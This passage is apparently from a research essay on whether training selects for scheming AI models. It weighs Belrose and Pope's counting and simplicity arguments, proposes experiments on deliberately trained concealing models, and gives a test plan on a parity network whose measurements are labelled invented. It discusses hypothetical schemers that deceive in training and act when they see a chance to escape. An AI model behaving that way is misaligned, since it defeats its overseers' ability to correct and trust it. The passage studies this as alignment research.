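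Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that "simplicity" has no fixed meaning in this debate. If it means a short description in a code that gives short names to likely outcomes, then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. If it means what training favours, Belrose and Pope think the evidence suggests that training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. They also tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape.

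They add that a general planner with a replaceable goal is inefficient, because it has to keep information that would be useful only for goals it doesn't have. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

| Consideration | Scarce resource | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One search procedure replaces many stored solutions | Description length | Internal search |
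| Training can work out the answers in advance | Running time | Stored solutions |
| Almost any simple goal will do | Description length of the goal | Scheming |
| The model has to work out when to deceive | Running time | Not scheming |
| Long chains of reasoning need many layers | Sequential steps | Not scheming |
| A general planner keeps information it doesn't need | Capacity | Specialised habits |

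The point about shallow networks applies most strongly to a single pass through a model. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a long chain of steps with modest depth, though the plan may then be visible in the text. The preference for gradual functions also has exceptions. Networks learn parity and modular addition, where the smallest change to the input changes the answer, because the training loss requires it. Belrose and Pope could fairly reply that nothing in the training loss requires scheming.

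Belrose and Pope's best-known argument parodies the claim that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers can have many different goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning, in which a space contains many more Xs than Ys, so one should expect an X unless there is some reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope argue that, by the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit the data and generalise. Since networks usually do generalise, the number of possibilities can't settle whether training will produce a schemer.

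One reply in the discussion of their essay is that a proper count already accounts for simplicity. Among programs 100 bits long, a function that needs 60 bits leaves 40 free, so 2⁴⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 90 bits has only 2¹⁰, about a billion times fewer. If we count programs instead of functions, we should therefore expect networks to find simple patterns and generalise. This makes counting a valid method again, but it doesn't show whether schemers have the shorter programs.

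Belrose and Pope extend the parody to simplicity by noting that an overfitted network could give a constant answer outside its training data, which sounds very simple. But such a network must also distinguish its training data from other inputs. In their example of four-digit addition, the network saw 992 of 100 million possible problems, and just specifying which 992 takes about 17,900 bits. By description length, the overfitted solution is probably much more complicated than addition. The parody still succeeds against any argument that counts only the simple part of a mechanism. To show that economy favours scheming, one would have to show that the bits saved on the goal exceed the bits needed for planning, concealment and judging when to act.

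How many extra bits scheming takes depends on what the model can already do. One argument in the same discussion is that a very capable model will be able to plan and deceive anyway, because other tasks require it, so scheming would add few bits. This argument concerns only the added bits, so it could be right even if the whole mechanism is very large. One reason for doubt, which Carlsmith gives, is that scheming may require more consistent pursuit of a goal than the training tasks do.

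Researchers could start with models they have trained to behave well only under certain conditions, and with honest models that perform equally well in training. They could then train both kinds further under different penalties on weight norm and on the length of the reasoning, to see which behaviour each penalty removes. If concealment disappeared only under the penalty on length, that would support the argument from speed. The experiment would provide little evidence about whether ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers would have put it there themselves.

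### A test plan

The steps below apply to an imaginary network, and all measurements are invented. The network has one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and computes the parity of eight bits. An analysis finds 12 units that appear to count the 1s in the input. A second network, from another training run, performs equally well with a lookup table of 128 units.

1. **Establish use.** Ablating the 12 units with several replacement values lowers accuracy from 100% to about 51%, while ablating 12 random others leaves it at 99%. The 12 units also keep working when random subsets of the remaining units are present.
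2. **Name the resource.** Here it is the number of hidden units. A claim about parameter norm would need separate measurements.
3. **Fix the performance level.** Every mechanism has to answer all 256 inputs correctly with a margin of at least 1. Accuracy alone would hide differences in loss, which may have decided the outcome in the character task.
4. **Measure the cost against baselines.** The circuit needs 12 units and the lookup table needs 128. The same search needs 90 units to reach this level in a network with random weights. The best known solution with one hidden layer needs 8.
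5. **Vary the budget.** Researchers place the 12 counting units and the 128 lookup units side by side in one network and halve their output weights, so that each mechanism supplies half of the answer. They make several copies and continue training them, with a penalty on the number of units in use that ranges from zero to strong.
6. **Predict which mechanism survives.** If training selects the counting circuit because it needs few units, its share of the output should grow with the penalty. The researchers write this down before they run step 5.

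Different results would support different conclusions:

| Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ablating the 12 units leaves accuracy at 99% | An analysis can find the circuit, but the network doesn't rely on it |
| The network relies on the circuit, but it needs 90 units where another mechanism needs 12 | Present but not efficient |
| The circuit needs 12 units, and its final share is 95% at every penalty, including zero | Efficient, but something else probably selects it |
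| The circuit needs 12 units, and its final share rises from 50% without a penalty to 98% with a strong one | Training under this penalty selects it for using few units |

The conclusion in the second case holds only if 90 is the fewest units that still work in that network. Otherwise, the search might have returned more units than it needed to. The conclusion is also only about the number of hidden units, so the same circuit could still be the one that needs the least weight.

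The third result would not explain why training selects the circuit. The circuit might form faster than the lookup table or reach a lower loss. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the lookup table a head start, and the second by holding the two losses equal. The fourth result would apply only to the penalty used in the experiment. To explain why the original network learned to count, researchers would also need to show that its own training put similar pressure on the number of units.

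Counting units is less useful in a language model because the units also do other work, so step 4 should measure the additional resources the mechanism needs where possible. Building a network with two complete mechanisms side by side is also rarely practical. Researchers can instead continue training copies of the model under different penalties, much as Circuit Condensation does for edges, and check after each stage whether the original circuit still produces the behaviour. If a much smaller mechanism takes over without any loss of performance, the original was present but not efficient.
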